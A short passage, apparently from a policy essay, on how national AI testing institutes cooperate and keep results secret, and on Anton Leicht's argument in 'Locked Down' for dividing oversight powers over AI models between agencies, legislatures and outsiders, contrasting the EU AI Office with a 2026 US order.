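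Cooperation followed the shared categories in these examples, but that doesn't show it depended on them. The international network of institutes first cooperated on tests outside the standard list, which were easier to share because they involved no secrets. Conversely, governments agree that weapons are dangerous, but the US nuclear agency's results remain secret, and so does the level of hacking skill that triggers review under the 2026 order.

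In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht defends security framing for real national-security risks, provided that governments divide the power to act on them between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outsiders. The EU comes closer to this than the United States, because its AI Office has published legal powers to examine models and can appoint independent experts. The American order gives Congress no formal role in deciding which models qualify for review.
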